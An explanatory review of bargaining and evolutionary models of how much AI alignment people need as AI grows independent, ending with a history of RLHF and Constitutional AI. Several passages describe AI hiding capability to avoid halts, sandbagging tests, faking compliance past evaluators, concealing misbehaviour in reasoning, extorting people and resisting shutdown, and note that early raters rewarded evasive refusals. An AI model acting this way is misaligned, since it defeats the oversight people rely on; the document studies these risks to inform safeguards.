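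The ceiling rises as AI makes resources more productive in human hands. If AI made them twenty times as productive, the break-even share would be 5 per cent, and exchange could in principle work up to an independence of 0.95. At full independence exchange cannot work, because an AI that doesn't care about people loses from every unit it leaves them.

People also won't necessarily get a good deal just because one is possible. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people's payoff falls to their disagreement point or to what the upkeep share provides, whichever is higher. Assuming the same fourfold productivity, an upkeep share of 5 per cent of resources, and a loss of half people's baseline if talks fail, a strong bargainer offers them about 9.5 per cent of the resources. That leaves them with half of what they had before AI, even if the AI can produce nothing without them. If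 they would instead lose 80 per cent of their baseline, the upkeep share sets the floor and they get less than a third of what they had before AI.

Mohseni traces one path on which AI makes resources three times as productive. Its capability, independence and bargaining power all rise, as do people's losses if talks fail. Exchange could in principle protect people until the AI's independence reached two-thirds, but its growing bargaining power pushes them below their baseline at only about one-third. He also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A mutually beneficial deal existed in 62 per cent of them, and people got one without alignment in 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts, but the gap between them shows that people can lose out even when a mutually beneficial deal exists.

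People also have leverage from the damage they could do if talks failed. Suppose they could destroy 300 units of output. Against an AI with a capability of 1,000, that is 30 per cent, more than the quarter they need, so even a fully independent AI would do better to leave them a quarter than to fight. Against a capability of 10,000, the same damage is only 3 per cent, too little to secure a quarter. Capability does matter here, because the threat weakens as the AI grows more capable, unless people's power to do damage grows with it. Even while the threat works, the relationship is no longer a mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

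### Suppliers who can undercut each other

So far people have bargained as one party. Now suppose the AI needs electricians, and two similar towns can each supply all it needs. Each town had a payoff of 0.63 before AI and would get 0.3 if it made no deal. If one asks for 0.5, the other can ask for 0.45 and take the contract. The towns keep undercutting each other until both ask for 0.3. Even if the AI depends entirely on electricians, the towns end up no better off than if they had made no deal.

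Mohseni proves this for two or more identical groups and concludes that leverage requires a chokepoint. The proof assumes that one group can meet the whole demand. If neither town had enough electricians on its own, each could hold out for a better deal. The towns could also form a union and bargain together, which works as long as neither makes a separate deal.

In another example, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. This elite stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above its baseline even when independence is only 0.5. Mohseni assumed that the majority has less bargaining power and loses more from conflict. If both groups are given the elite's values for these, the gap between them at independence of 0.5 disappears.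 The example therefore doesn't prove that majorities must lose, but it shows that a population can be well off on average while most of its members are worse off than before. It also shows that control of chips, by a government or anyone else, protects the public only if whoever has that control chooses to use it that way.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that people will always have something to sell. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a March 2024 Noahpinion essay that he reposted with clarifications in 2026. He grants that AI may become better than people at every task, but says that computing power will be limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long doctor's appointment, while a human doctor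 produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, it makes sense to use it there and leave the appointment to the human. Smith argues that this remains true as AI becomes more plentiful, because a richer society finds more valuable things for it to do.

Mohseni accepts the logic of comparative advantage but denies that it is enough. It means that people add something, so independence is below 1. For people to keep their old standard of living, what they add must also be worth more than the resources they need, and they must be able to avoid undercutting each other. Smith's doctor adds $200 an hour. If the land and energy that support her for that hour would earn $300 in a data centre, she still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but an owner who cared only about output would rather use them for the data centre.

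The two disagree less than this suggests, because Smith makes the same exception himself. His argument needs limits that apply only to AI. Computing power is one, but energy isn't, since people need it too. He accepts that if making more computing power took only energy, starving people to make more AI could be profitable. He thinks this unlikely, partly because chip factories are so expensive and partly because governments would step in. In the repost he describes his essay as a case for some legal limit on how much land and energy data centres can take. That limit is a control point that would protect people by law where the value of their labour no longer did.

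### A protist and the American horse

Mitochondria have lived inside far larger hosts for more than a billion years, which is a counterexample to the claim that unequal partnerships fail. Mohseni answers that the weaker partner in such cases lasts because the stronger one still needs it or controls its reproduction, and he cites two cases in which the need ended.

*Monocercomonoides* is a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla. Its relatives live with little oxygen, and their mitochondria have shrunk to remnants, many of which no longer produce energy. Cells generally kept these remnants because they also assemble clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins require. Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues sequenced the genome of *Monocercomonoides* and found none of the genes that mark a mitochondrion (*A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, 2016). Similar searches did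 find the genes for other cell structures, so the method probably didn't just miss them. The cell instead had a set of bacterial genes for assembling the clusters elsewhere in the cell.

The replacement seems to have come before the loss. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016) reports that a related species still has a remnant of the organelle but already relies on the bacterial genes, so the common ancestor of the two species probably had those genes. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) found that two more species in the same group lack mitochondria, which dates the loss to about 100 million years ago.

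This matches the pattern in the root fungi, where a loss lasts when something replaces the partner. But it is the only known loss of a mitochondrion, and the related species shows that the organelle can outlast its most important job. The parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* has a remnant that makes no energy and probably no iron–sulphur clusters. The cell keeps it, probably because it makes a compound the parasite needs to form cysts. If AI is similar, which is only an inference, some minor human task could keep people necessary long after AI had taken over research and engineering. But people might be in as weak a position as the remnant, which has lost its own genome and imports all its proteins from the cell.

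The horse's decline was much faster. The United States had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 but only 3.1 million in 1960, as tractors and motor vehicles took over their work (Kilby 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*). Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but Smith notes on Noahpinion that this didn't save them, because the urban land they occupied and the time people spent caring for them had become more valuable in other uses.

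The numbers then recovered. A survey for the horse industry put the population at 9.2 million in 2003, though it used a different method from the earlier counts. People now keep horses mostly for recreation and company. In Mohseni's terms this is a mutualism that rests on care, and it supports his view that care can take over when exchange ends. Horses are still the weaker partner, and their owners decide how many there will be and which of them breed.

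People start from a stronger position than either precedent suggests, because they own nearly everything at the outset, whereas horses never owned land or wrote the laws about it. How much people would lose if talks failed depends on whether anyone can take what they own.

### How much alignment people would then need

Once AI is fully independent, exchange gives people nothing, and their position depends on α. When the AI also has all the bargaining power, the alignment people need is

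κ / (κ + the slope of H at the break-even share)

The slope measures how much people gain from slightly more resources at the point where they are as well off as before. With fourfold productivity, it is 4/e, or about 1.47. At a capability of 10, the required alignment is 10/11.47, or 0.87. At 1,000, it is 1,000/1,001.47, or 0.9985. The AI has to care more about people as it becomes more capable, because it could use the resources it leaves to them to produce more of whatever else it wants. The exact figures mean little by themselves because they depend on the units for the two payoffs, but the required alignment would rise towards 1 in any fixed units.

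This rise depends on the assumption that, as AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value of that unit to people at their break-even share. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. It would fail if AI made people's resources more productive at the same rate as its own. For example, if capability rises from 10 to 1,000 and human productivity from 4 to 400, the required alignment stays at 0.87, and people need only a quarter of 1 per cent of all resources to be as well off as before, though an AI with no alignment would still not give them even that.

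Mohseni doubts that productivity could keep pace, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can cut the amounts only so far. For the AI's side, he relies partly on the argument that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. That argument doesn't cover goals that can be fully met. An AI whose task is to run a hospital within its budget, for example, has little use for resources far beyond what the hospital needs. In the runs where the value of the AI's goal did not grow with its capability, no combination of parameters required an alignment of 0.9 or more. The claim that people need some alignment once AI is independent is therefore well supported within the model, but they need nearly perfect alignment only if AI goals turn out to be insatiable, and whether they will is unknown.

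### Would an AI that doesn't need people leave them alone?

Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that as people matter less to the economy, it becomes easier for AI to harm them, but there is also less reason to. Hunter-gatherers, for example, control so little of the world that they rarely get in the way of other people's plans. Wild animals are a more worrying comparison, because people kill them unintentionally when clearing forests. Barnett thinks people would fare better than animals because they can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also adopt a norm against harming the less capable, to protect themselves once newer systems surpass them. He expects people to get at least a "comfortable retirement".

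In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes replied that AI systems which did not care about people could gain by working together to take what people own. A negotiated settlement would then amount to extortion, and its terms would get worse for people as they had less to offer. Barnett answered that even extortion would probably leave people no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth, though he acknowledged he had not fully defended this claim.

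Mohseni agrees with Barnett about one case, where the AI can get what it wants without touching anything people have. If talks fail in that case, the mutualism ends but people keep their baseline. People end up worse off only if the AI wants resources they are using, which it can get by outbidding them. Hunter-gatherers are an awkward example, because many of them lost their land to farmers and ranchers who had no particular ill will toward them.

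People may want to be able to correct the AI as well as have a comfortable retirement. Mohseni extends the model to include this, and finds that some alignment is then necessary even if the AI's goal is bounded. The more effective the oversight, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. Suppose people value control and consumption equally, and the AI's goal is fully met. If people with full control would correct the AI half the time, it needs an alignment of 0.5 to accept this. If they would always correct it, it needs 0.67.

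### The danger of the transition

In Mohseni's two-period version of the model, people can halt the move to more capable and independent AI after the first period and keep the terms they have. If they let it go ahead, the two sides bargain again, with the AI in a stronger position. Some later split might be better for both sides than halting, but the AI cannot credibly promise that split because by then nothing would hold it to the promise. People therefore halt, and both sides miss out on the gains.

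In a worked case where capability rises from 2 to 100, such wasteful halts occur in 65 per cent of the possible later situations if the AI has no alignment, and in 86 per cent if its alignment is 0.8. The share is higher at 0.8 because an AI that cares a good deal gives people excellent terms early on, so they have more to lose, but doesn't care enough to keep those terms once it is powerful. The halts disappear only when alignment reaches slightly above 0.995. In this example, good treatment by a weak AI would give people no assurance that it would treat them well once it was powerful.

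To halt an AI at the right moment, people also need to know how capable it is. If they would halt any highly capable AI they could identify, every such AI does better by appearing weaker, as long as hiding takes little enough effort and is likely enough to succeed. That includes an aligned AI that expects to do good if it continues. In the model's equilibrium, where highly capable systems are fairly rare, they all hide, so people learn little about a system's capability from a low score and nothing about its alignment from an attempt to hide. Researchers have shown that language models can deliberately underperform on capability tests when made to.

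### Contracts and courts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a legal way to avoid conflict between humans and AI systems. Under present law, AI systems are property, and a company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will switch it off or retrain it. A capable system would therefore have reason to resist, and its owner would have reason to attack first. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A promise of peace would not help, because after a betrayal nobody would be left to enforce it.

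They would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. People could then, for example, trade computing power for a cancer treatment. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and the expected gains from billions of later deals would give both sides a reason not to fight. They argue that a right not to be switched off would work less well, because it benefits the AI only at people's expense, while trade benefits both sides.

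Mohseni objects that these gains shrink as AI stops needing what people sell, and that none are left to protect once AI is fully independent. Salib and Goldstein expect people to keep a comparative advantage for longer than many think, but they exclude the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Their argument is about avoiding war, and a lasting peace could still leave people worse off than before AI.

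Law can do more than support trade. Pensioners keep their homes although no employer needs them, because courts and police enforce their claims. Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce those claims. If another AI does it, people depend on how much that AI cares about them, and if the AI is built to restrict itself, that is a form of alignment. This seems right for a world in which people have no leverage left. Until then, judges and police are human, and a law that makes property harder to seize reduces what people would lose if talks failed.

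### Who the second party is

Today no AI owns anything or bargains on its own account. In Mohseni's model, if AI remains a tool, the second party is the people who control it, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. On that reading, the model already applies to a company and its raters, who can undercut each other and whose labour the company may soon no longer need.

Competition between AI systems, or between companies, would raise the human share to at most 1 − θ, the whole value of what people contribute. But copies of one model might bargain as a single party instead of competing. When Mohseni lets AI variants compete for resources, he finds that alignment lasts only while misaligned variants reliably suffer losses.

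The model also assumes that independence will rise, but new work for people might keep appearing, as it has since most people were farmers. It also reduces independence to a single number, although independence depends on the period considered. An AI lineage that could run existing data centres for two years without people, but could not make a chip, would be almost fully independent over a month and hardly independent over twenty years. If it could safely wait, people's leverage would depend on the longer period, and chip-making might matter more than all the office work that AI had taken over.

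### What to do while people still have leverage

Mohseni draws six recommendations from the model. Governments and researchers should track how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as how capable AI is. People should keep some ability to make AI worse off, since this is the only leverage they will have once it no longer needs them. Any mechanism that binds AI to future terms should be in place while people can still halt the transition, because AI will have more bargaining power later. A decision to halt should not depend on capability alone, or capable systems will have a reason to hide what they can do. Misaligned variants should expect to lose at least as much as aligned ones give up for people's sake, and monitors should come from outside the population they watch. Anyone who proposes to control computing should have to explain who will benefit.

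The second of these carries a risk that the model leaves out. If Salib and Goldstein are right, a standing ability to cripple AI would give a capable system a reason to disarm people early. The danger would be smaller if people could use that ability only in defined circumstances, such as after a court order, and the AI had good reason to believe this.

The first recommendation is the easiest to act on, but a single percentage would be of little use. The paired bacteria looked wholly dependent on each other even though one strain was a single mutation away from living alone. For each input, a useful measure would show how long AI reproduction could continue without the people who supply it and how quickly a company could find a substitute if it had to.

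## An evolutionary model: when human help rewards AI that serves people

Mohseni worked out what terms an AI would accept, but the evolutionary model that Lo and Zhao, both at MIT, released in November 2026 involves no negotiation. In their model, AI systems that behave differently leave different numbers of copies, and people influence those numbers by choosing which systems to repair after a failure. Lo and Zhao found that these choices can favour AI that benefits people, as Butler supposed, if people repair helpful systems more readily than others and AI can't do much of the repair itself.

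### Copies that fail together

The individual in the evolutionary model is an instance, a fixed amount of compute enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. A large deployed model counts as many instances. Instances in the same lineage share weights, and often data centres and software. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation.

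In each generation, an instance acts in either a self-directed or an aligned way. If it is self-directed, it spends all its earnings on running more copies. If it is aligned, it spends a fraction of its earnings on a service to people, such as public-health work, and so pays for fewer copies. "Aligned" describes behaviour here, whereas Mohseni used "alignment" to mean the weight an AI gives to human welfare. Each instance inherits its lineage's fixed probability of acting in the aligned way.

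Most generations are normal, but occasionally a shock such as a fault in the shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown hits every instance of a lineage at once. After a shock, an instance leaves copies only if something restores it. Human restoration includes engineers restarting and patching systems, and arguably also users pressing for a model's return, as GPT-4o's users did in 2025. Autonomous restoration is any recovery the lineage can carry out without people.

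Lo and Zhao call the probability that people restore an aligned instance the targeting accuracy. The probability that people restore a self-directed instance is one minus this accuracy. At an accuracy of 90 per cent, they restore nine in ten aligned instances and one in ten self-directed ones. At 50 per cent, they restore half of each, so an instance's behaviour doesn't affect its chance of being restored.

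### Why a lineage gains from insurance

A lineage that helps people makes fewer copies in every normal generation, but it can still outgrow one that doesn't, because growth factors multiply across generations. Long-run growth therefore depends on the average of their logarithms, and a single factor close to zero can cancel many good ones. For example, a lineage that doubles nine times and then loses everything has no members left, however high its arithmetic average growth was.

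The AI model derives from *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012), which gives the example of animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Three-quarters of generations are sunny, and in those only the valley nests produce young. In a rainy generation the valley floods and only the plateau nests succeed. An individual does best by always choosing the valley. In a simulation that started with ten animals of each type, the lineage that always nested in the valley had nearly 16 million members after thirteen generations, while a lineage that put three-quarters of its nests there had about 31,000. The valley-only lineage then died out in its first rainy generation, and the mixed lineage had 174 million members by generation 25.

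Splitting nests between the valley and the plateau helps a lineage only because rain falls on every nest at once. Brennan and Lo show that if each nest had its own weather, the lineage should put them all in the valley, since most nests in a large population would escape the flood. The AI version of the model therefore depends on failures that take down a whole lineage together. Aligned instances in such a lineage are like the nests on the plateau: they do worse in normal times, but people restore them after a shock.

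### How much alignment selection favours

Let p now stand for the probability of a shock and c for the cost of alignment, as a share of what an instance would otherwise spend on copies. Suppose targeting is perfect and the lineage can't restore itself. If a share f of its instances are aligned, the number of copies it has after a shock is proportional to f, and the number after a normal generation is proportional to 1 − cf. Apart from a constant, its long-run growth rate is

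p ln(f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

Long-run growth is highest when the aligned share of a lineage is f = p/c. With a shock probability p of 0.02 and an alignment cost c of 0.05, that share is 0.40. A lineage with no aligned instances would grow slightly faster until the first shock destroyed it. A fully aligned lineage would recover best from shocks but give up 5 per cent of its growth in every normal generation, compared with 2 per cent for a lineage with the 0.40 share.

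The general formula subtracts two terms. Let s be the targeting accuracy, which must be above one half, and let a be the lineage's autonomous restoration capacity as a fraction of human capacity. When people only restore failed systems and don't reward them at other times, the favoured share is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

or zero if this comes out negative, and one if it comes out above one. Lo and Zhao call the first term the hedge, because it measures what alignment is worth as insurance. The second is leakage, the restoration that self-directed instances get from people by mistake. The third is substitution, the restoration that the lineage provides for itself. Both give a lineage some protection that it doesn't have to earn by helping people.

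With the same shock probability and cost, the formula gives these shares:

| Targeting accuracy | Autonomous capacity, relative to human | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Less accurate targeting also makes self-repair more damaging to alignment, because an aligned instance can expect less extra help. With perfect targeting, alignment disappears once autonomous capacity reaches about 0.41 of human capacity, but with 90 per cent accuracy it disappears at about 0.23. If accuracy is below about 78 per cent, selection favours zero alignment even in a lineage that can't restore itself.

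The figure of 0.41 is surprisingly low. At that point people still supply about 70 per cent of the restoration an aligned instance gets. By most measures the lineage still depends heavily on them, yet it no longer gains from helping them. In Mohseni's bargaining model, exchange also stops protecting people before AI is fully independent.

Total dependence on people doesn't favour alignment either if people repair every AI alike. A technician who replaces a failed server usually doesn't know which model was running on it or how that model behaved. If all human repair worked like this, helpful and unhelpful instances would get the same repairs, but only the helpful ones would spend resources on helping. Selection would then eliminate alignment even if no AI could survive a single shock without people.

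Repairs after rare failures are a weak incentive in any case, but people can also reward helpful systems in normal times with money, data or hardware. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours full alignment once the extra reward an aligned instance can expect covers the cost of alignment. If alignment costs 5 per cent of an instance's normal earnings and people can tell aligned instances from unaligned ones with 90 per cent accuracy, a reward of 6.25 per cent of those earnings is enough. This holds however well AI can repair itself, which makes regular rewards seem a much more durable incentive than repair. But the required reward is a percentage of AI's earnings, so if those grew a hundredfold, people would have to provide a hundred times as much.

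### Self-repair and sheer numbers

A lineage can also use part of its revenue to pay for its own restoration, for example through backup systems. Self-funded restoration and alignment both reduce growth in normal times but provide protection after a shock, so selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same loss of growth. Alignment gives (2s − 1)/c units of human restoration for each unit of earnings spent on people. At a cost of c = 0.05, this is 20 units with perfect targeting (s = 1) and 16 with 90 per cent accuracy (s = 0.9).

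If spending on self-repair gives even slightly more than spending on people, the favoured share of aligned instances drops straight to zero, rather than declining gradually as in the table, where autonomous capacity was free. With perfect targeting, the lineage gives up 2 per cent of its earnings both before and after the change, but people get none of it afterwards. The equivalent change between species is called abandonment. It would be hard to predict here, because a small improvement in repair technology could cause it.

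Alignment can also disappear without any improvement in technology. Suppose people can restore only a limited number of systems after a shock. If the number of instances doubles, the human help available to each halves, while its own capacity for repair stays the same. Take a lineage of a million instances, each with a repair capacity of its own that is a tenth of the human capacity available to it. With perfect targeting, alignment disappears when the lineage grows to slightly more than four million. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. If it can't, shocks reduce the number of instances, more help becomes available to each one that remains, and alignment may return.

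The severity of this dilution depends on the kind of repair. One engineer can write a software patch that restores every copy of a model, and a million more copies don't make the patch less useful. Replacing burnt-out processors takes more work for every additional machine, so dilution seems a greater danger where hardware is the problem. Lo and Zhao treat restoration as scarce when they study dilution and as freely shareable when they study human numbers, and each assumption fits some repairs.

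### Who bothers to check

To target help accurately, someone has to find out how a system behaves, which may take weeks of testing, and then refuse to restore it if it is useful but self-directed. If this makes AI more helpful in general, people who did none of the checking benefit just as much. Targeting is then a public good, and people have a reason to leave the work to others.

Lo and Zhao model this with people who target their help and people who help indiscriminately. If the benefits of aligned AI reach both groups equally, the first group does worse by exactly the cost of checking, and its share of the population falls towards zero. Targeting can survive if those who do it get a benefit that others don't. A hospital that audits the AI systems it uses, for instance, may get safer ones on its own wards. But targeting also needs enough participants. Suppose people who target never make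 a mistake, everyone else helps at random, and AI can't restore itself. With the shock probability and cost used above, those who target must then make more than 55 per cent of all restoration decisions before selection favours any alignment. Below that level, checking has no effect on AI, so it doesn't bring even the private benefit, and people have less reason to start doing it.

In the model, careful people disappear because they have fewer descendants, a process far too slow to matter if AI changes every few months. The argument works better for companies. A cloud provider that vets its customers' models has higher costs than one that doesn't, and could lose business to that competitor within a year. A law requiring every provider to do the same vetting would remove that disadvantage, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change their result.

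### What happens to human numbers

Human numbers may fall even if some AI instances are aligned. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population would grow steadily without AI, that aligned instances speed this growth and that self-directed ones slow it. The effect increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If it can increase without limit, and a self-directed instance does half as much harm as an aligned one does good, at least a third of instances must be aligned to keep human numbers from eventually falling. A lineage for which selection favours an aligned share of 0.20 would fall short. If AI could also outgrow the human population without human help, people would die out in the model.

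This does not happen if AI has no autonomous restoration. As human numbers fall, people can restore less, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. A smaller AI population does less harm, so human numbers can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions AI cannot drive human numbers to zero. In one simulation the two populations rise and fall in turn, somewhat like predators and prey. The result does not limit how far human numbers could fall before they recover. It also requires autonomous restoration to be exactly zero, so it does not cover a lineage that could restart its own servers, even if it could never build one.

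Where AI can restore itself, luck may decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations in which more people meant more restoration, and hence more reason for AI to be aligned. The simulations started identically and differed only in when shocks came. In 52 per cent, alignment reached the level people needed within ten human generations. One successful run had five shocks in the first human generation, compared with only one in a run that ended badly. The shocks had held AI numbers down while the human population grew. More reliable AI would therefore be worse for people in this model. It would also weaken the hedge, since a lineage that rarely fails needs little insurance.

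These results about human survival are the least secure part of the model. The model assumes that self-directed AI harms people, but a lineage that only copied itself on spare machines might do little harm. Population growth is also a poor measure of how well people live, since birth rates have fallen in most countries as they have become richer. The formula for the aligned share does not rely on that assumption or that measure.

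The formula needs numbers that nobody has. In the model, a shock destroys every instance that isn't restored, and Lo and Zhao know of no record of such events that would show how often they happen. A probability of 0.02 per generation means one shock every 12 to 50 years, depending on the length of a generation. They drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they thought reasonable, assuming no autonomous restoration, and alignment reached the level people needed in only 2.4 per cent of them. When they made all four main ranges more favourable, the figure rose to 99.7 per cent. The model can therefore show which changes help or harm people, but it can't forecast how much alignment there will be.

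### Restrictions and what follows them

People can also intervene directly by refusing to deploy or fund systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao find that harsher restrictions produce more alignment only up to a point, because a lineage can escape the penalty without helping anyone.

In the paper's example, real compliance reduces a lineage's copies by 10 per cent, faking compliance by 15 per cent, and copying through channels that people don't control by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one in ten honest or openly self-directed instances, and they never detect faking. Instances they judge non-compliant lose a share of their copies as a penalty. If the penalty is 30 per cent, compliant lineages keep about 87 per cent of their potential growth, fakers 85 per cent and openly self-directed lineages 73 per cent. If it is 90 per cent, compliant lineages keep only 82 per cent, because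 evaluators wrongly punish some of them, and fakers do best, still at 85 per cent. Compliance does best when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent.

Mohseni's rule has no such upper limit. It says that misaligned variants should lose, on average, at least as much as aligned ones give up. If aligned variants leave people 10 per cent of resources and monitors catch 40 per cent of the misaligned ones, monitors must take at least a quarter of the resources of each one they catch. Taking more never does harm, because Mohseni assumes that monitors never punish an aligned variant by mistake. Real evaluators make mistakes, so improving evaluation is safer than making penalties harsher.

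Some evidence suggests that AI systems respond to penalties in this way. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and continued it. Müller and colleagues expect that attempts to eradicate AI that reproduces without human control would similarly favour the strains best at evading them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees about the mechanism but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

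Even if restrictions produce real alignment, it fades after they end unless people keep rewarding it in some other way. If alignment reduces reproduction by 5 per cent per AI generation and people help all systems alike, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to roughly 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 AI generations, or about one human generation. If people keep targeting their help at aligned systems, alignment settles at the share given by the formula, but this can take a very long time. In three simulated cases with long-run shares of 0.20, 0.38 and 0.48, the aligned share averaged at least 0.87 over the first human generation after restrictions ended. Anyone who checked during that time might conclude that the restrictions had worked and were no longer necessary.

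However, selection can only work on variants that exist. If controls had eliminated every self-directed lineage, the population would drift only as far as the least aligned lineage left, until somebody built a less aligned one. So it matters whether people have removed misaligned lineages altogether or only made them rare.

People may also lose the ability to impose restrictions. To judge AI independently, they need skills that don't rely on it, but keeping up those skills reduces their normal output and helps only when AI fails. Lo and Zhao apply the same insurance formula to people. If independence reduces normal output by 30 per cent and there is a one-in-ten chance of a serious AI failure in each human generation, selection favours independence in a third of people. If failures become ten times rarer, that share falls to about 3 per cent.

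### Copies that act alike

The valley and plateau example works because some animals nest in each place. For AI, some instances of a lineage must likewise be aligned while others are self-directed. But copies of one model may not differ in this way, because they have the same weights and may all do the same thing in the same situation.

Lo and Zhao also examine the extreme case in which every instance of a lineage acts alike in each generation. Mixing aligned and unaligned behaviour then doesn't protect the lineage from shocks, so selection favours either full alignment or none. With a shock probability of 0.02, a cost of 0.05 and perfect targeting, their formula gives full alignment when autonomous capacity is below about 0.09 of human capacity, and none above that. If targeting is only 90 per cent accurate, it gives no alignment, even if the lineage can't restore itself. Coordination can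 therefore raise the aligned share from 0.40 to 1 under ideal conditions, but it makes alignment much easier to lose. Real lineages probably fall between the two cases, since their copies receive different instructions and do different jobs.

### Developers who choose

Companies currently decide which AI models to build and copy, whereas the evolutionary model treats the spread of AI as something that happens to lineages. Boudry and Friederich, who compare AI to domesticated animals, also point out that developers borrow improvements from one another's models and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. A model may then owe much of its behaviour to sources outside its own lineage, which leaves less for natural selection to act on.

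Developers who choose models for their helpfulness don't have to wait for a shock to find out which ones deserve restoring. Boudry notes that when a model appears to deceive people, laboratories retrain it and select against the behaviour in later versions. In Lo and Zhao's terms, this is targeting in every generation, and it could favour alignment far more strongly than occasional repairs. But it works only if developers want what benefits people in general and can recognise it. A company may instead deliberately select the models that bring in the most revenue, whether or not they benefit people.

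*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, the companion paper by Lo and Zhao (2026), examines what happens when the selector uses the wrong criterion. Blind selection can spread a good behaviour only if some individuals already have it, and may take a very long time if few do. A system that generates many variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best adapts faster, as long as it learns well enough from the results. But if its test measures the wrong thing, more variants only bring it to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its scores keep improving. Selection on real outcomes may eventually correct the error, but slowly. For example, a developer who judged models by how much users liked their answers could get very good flatterers within a few generations.

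## Human raters and the methods that replaced part of their work

To train a model to give answers people like, a developer first has to find out which answers they like. In 2022, a company that wanted its model to follow instructions had no good alternative to paying people to read answers and rank them. Developers have since found two. They can have another AI model judge the answers, which is partner switching, or they can train on problems where a program checks the answer and no one has to judge it, which is abandonment. Neither method has replaced human raters entirely, and both now depend on a good deal of paid human work.

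### Forty contractors and a reward model

A language model trained only to predict web text is a poor assistant. Asked for a recipe, it may write more requests for recipes, because such lists exist online. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3, a model of this kind, into InstructGPT, which usually does what the user asks. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model practises answering and gets higher rewards for the kinds of answers people prefer.

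To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 requests. For each request in a larger set of about 33,000, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this collects opinions much faster than showing people one pair at a time.

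The researchers then used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the contractors' choices as well as possible, on the assumption that

P(a rater prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance is 50 per cent. A one-point lead raises it to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead to 88 per cent.

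In the last step, InstructGPT answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty kept InstructGPT from drifting too far from the version that had imitated the contractors. Contractors took no part in this step, so even in the original method a model of their preferences, rather than the contractors themselves, scored most of the answers InstructGPT learned from.

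Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. By this measure, training on the opinions of a few dozen people improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger.

### Another model as the rater

Nine months later, a team at Anthropic replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a model's (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022, *Constitutional AI*). In their method, a model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply, then criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. It repeats the criticism and rewriting until it has done both four times, and the researchers train a fresh model on the rewritten answers. That model then writes two answers to each request, and a feedback model chooses between them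 using a principle, for instance to pick the answer a wise and polite person would be more likely to give. The researchers train a reward model on these choices, and the rest of the procedure is the same as OpenAI's.

The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness without human labels. People still did other parts of the work. Researchers wrote the 16 principles, and crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the requests meant to provoke harmful responses. The reward model was trained on the feedback model's comparisons together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowdworkers also judged the finished models and found those trained on AI feedback more harmless than those trained on human feedback.

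This comparison favoured the AI because the earlier raters had been rewarding evasive refusals, and by the time of the final test Anthropic had told its judges to prefer answers that explained an objection. This change is also an argument for the new method, since a developer who changes their mind about what counts as a good answer can rewrite a principle in an afternoon, far faster than they could replace tens of thousands of human labels.

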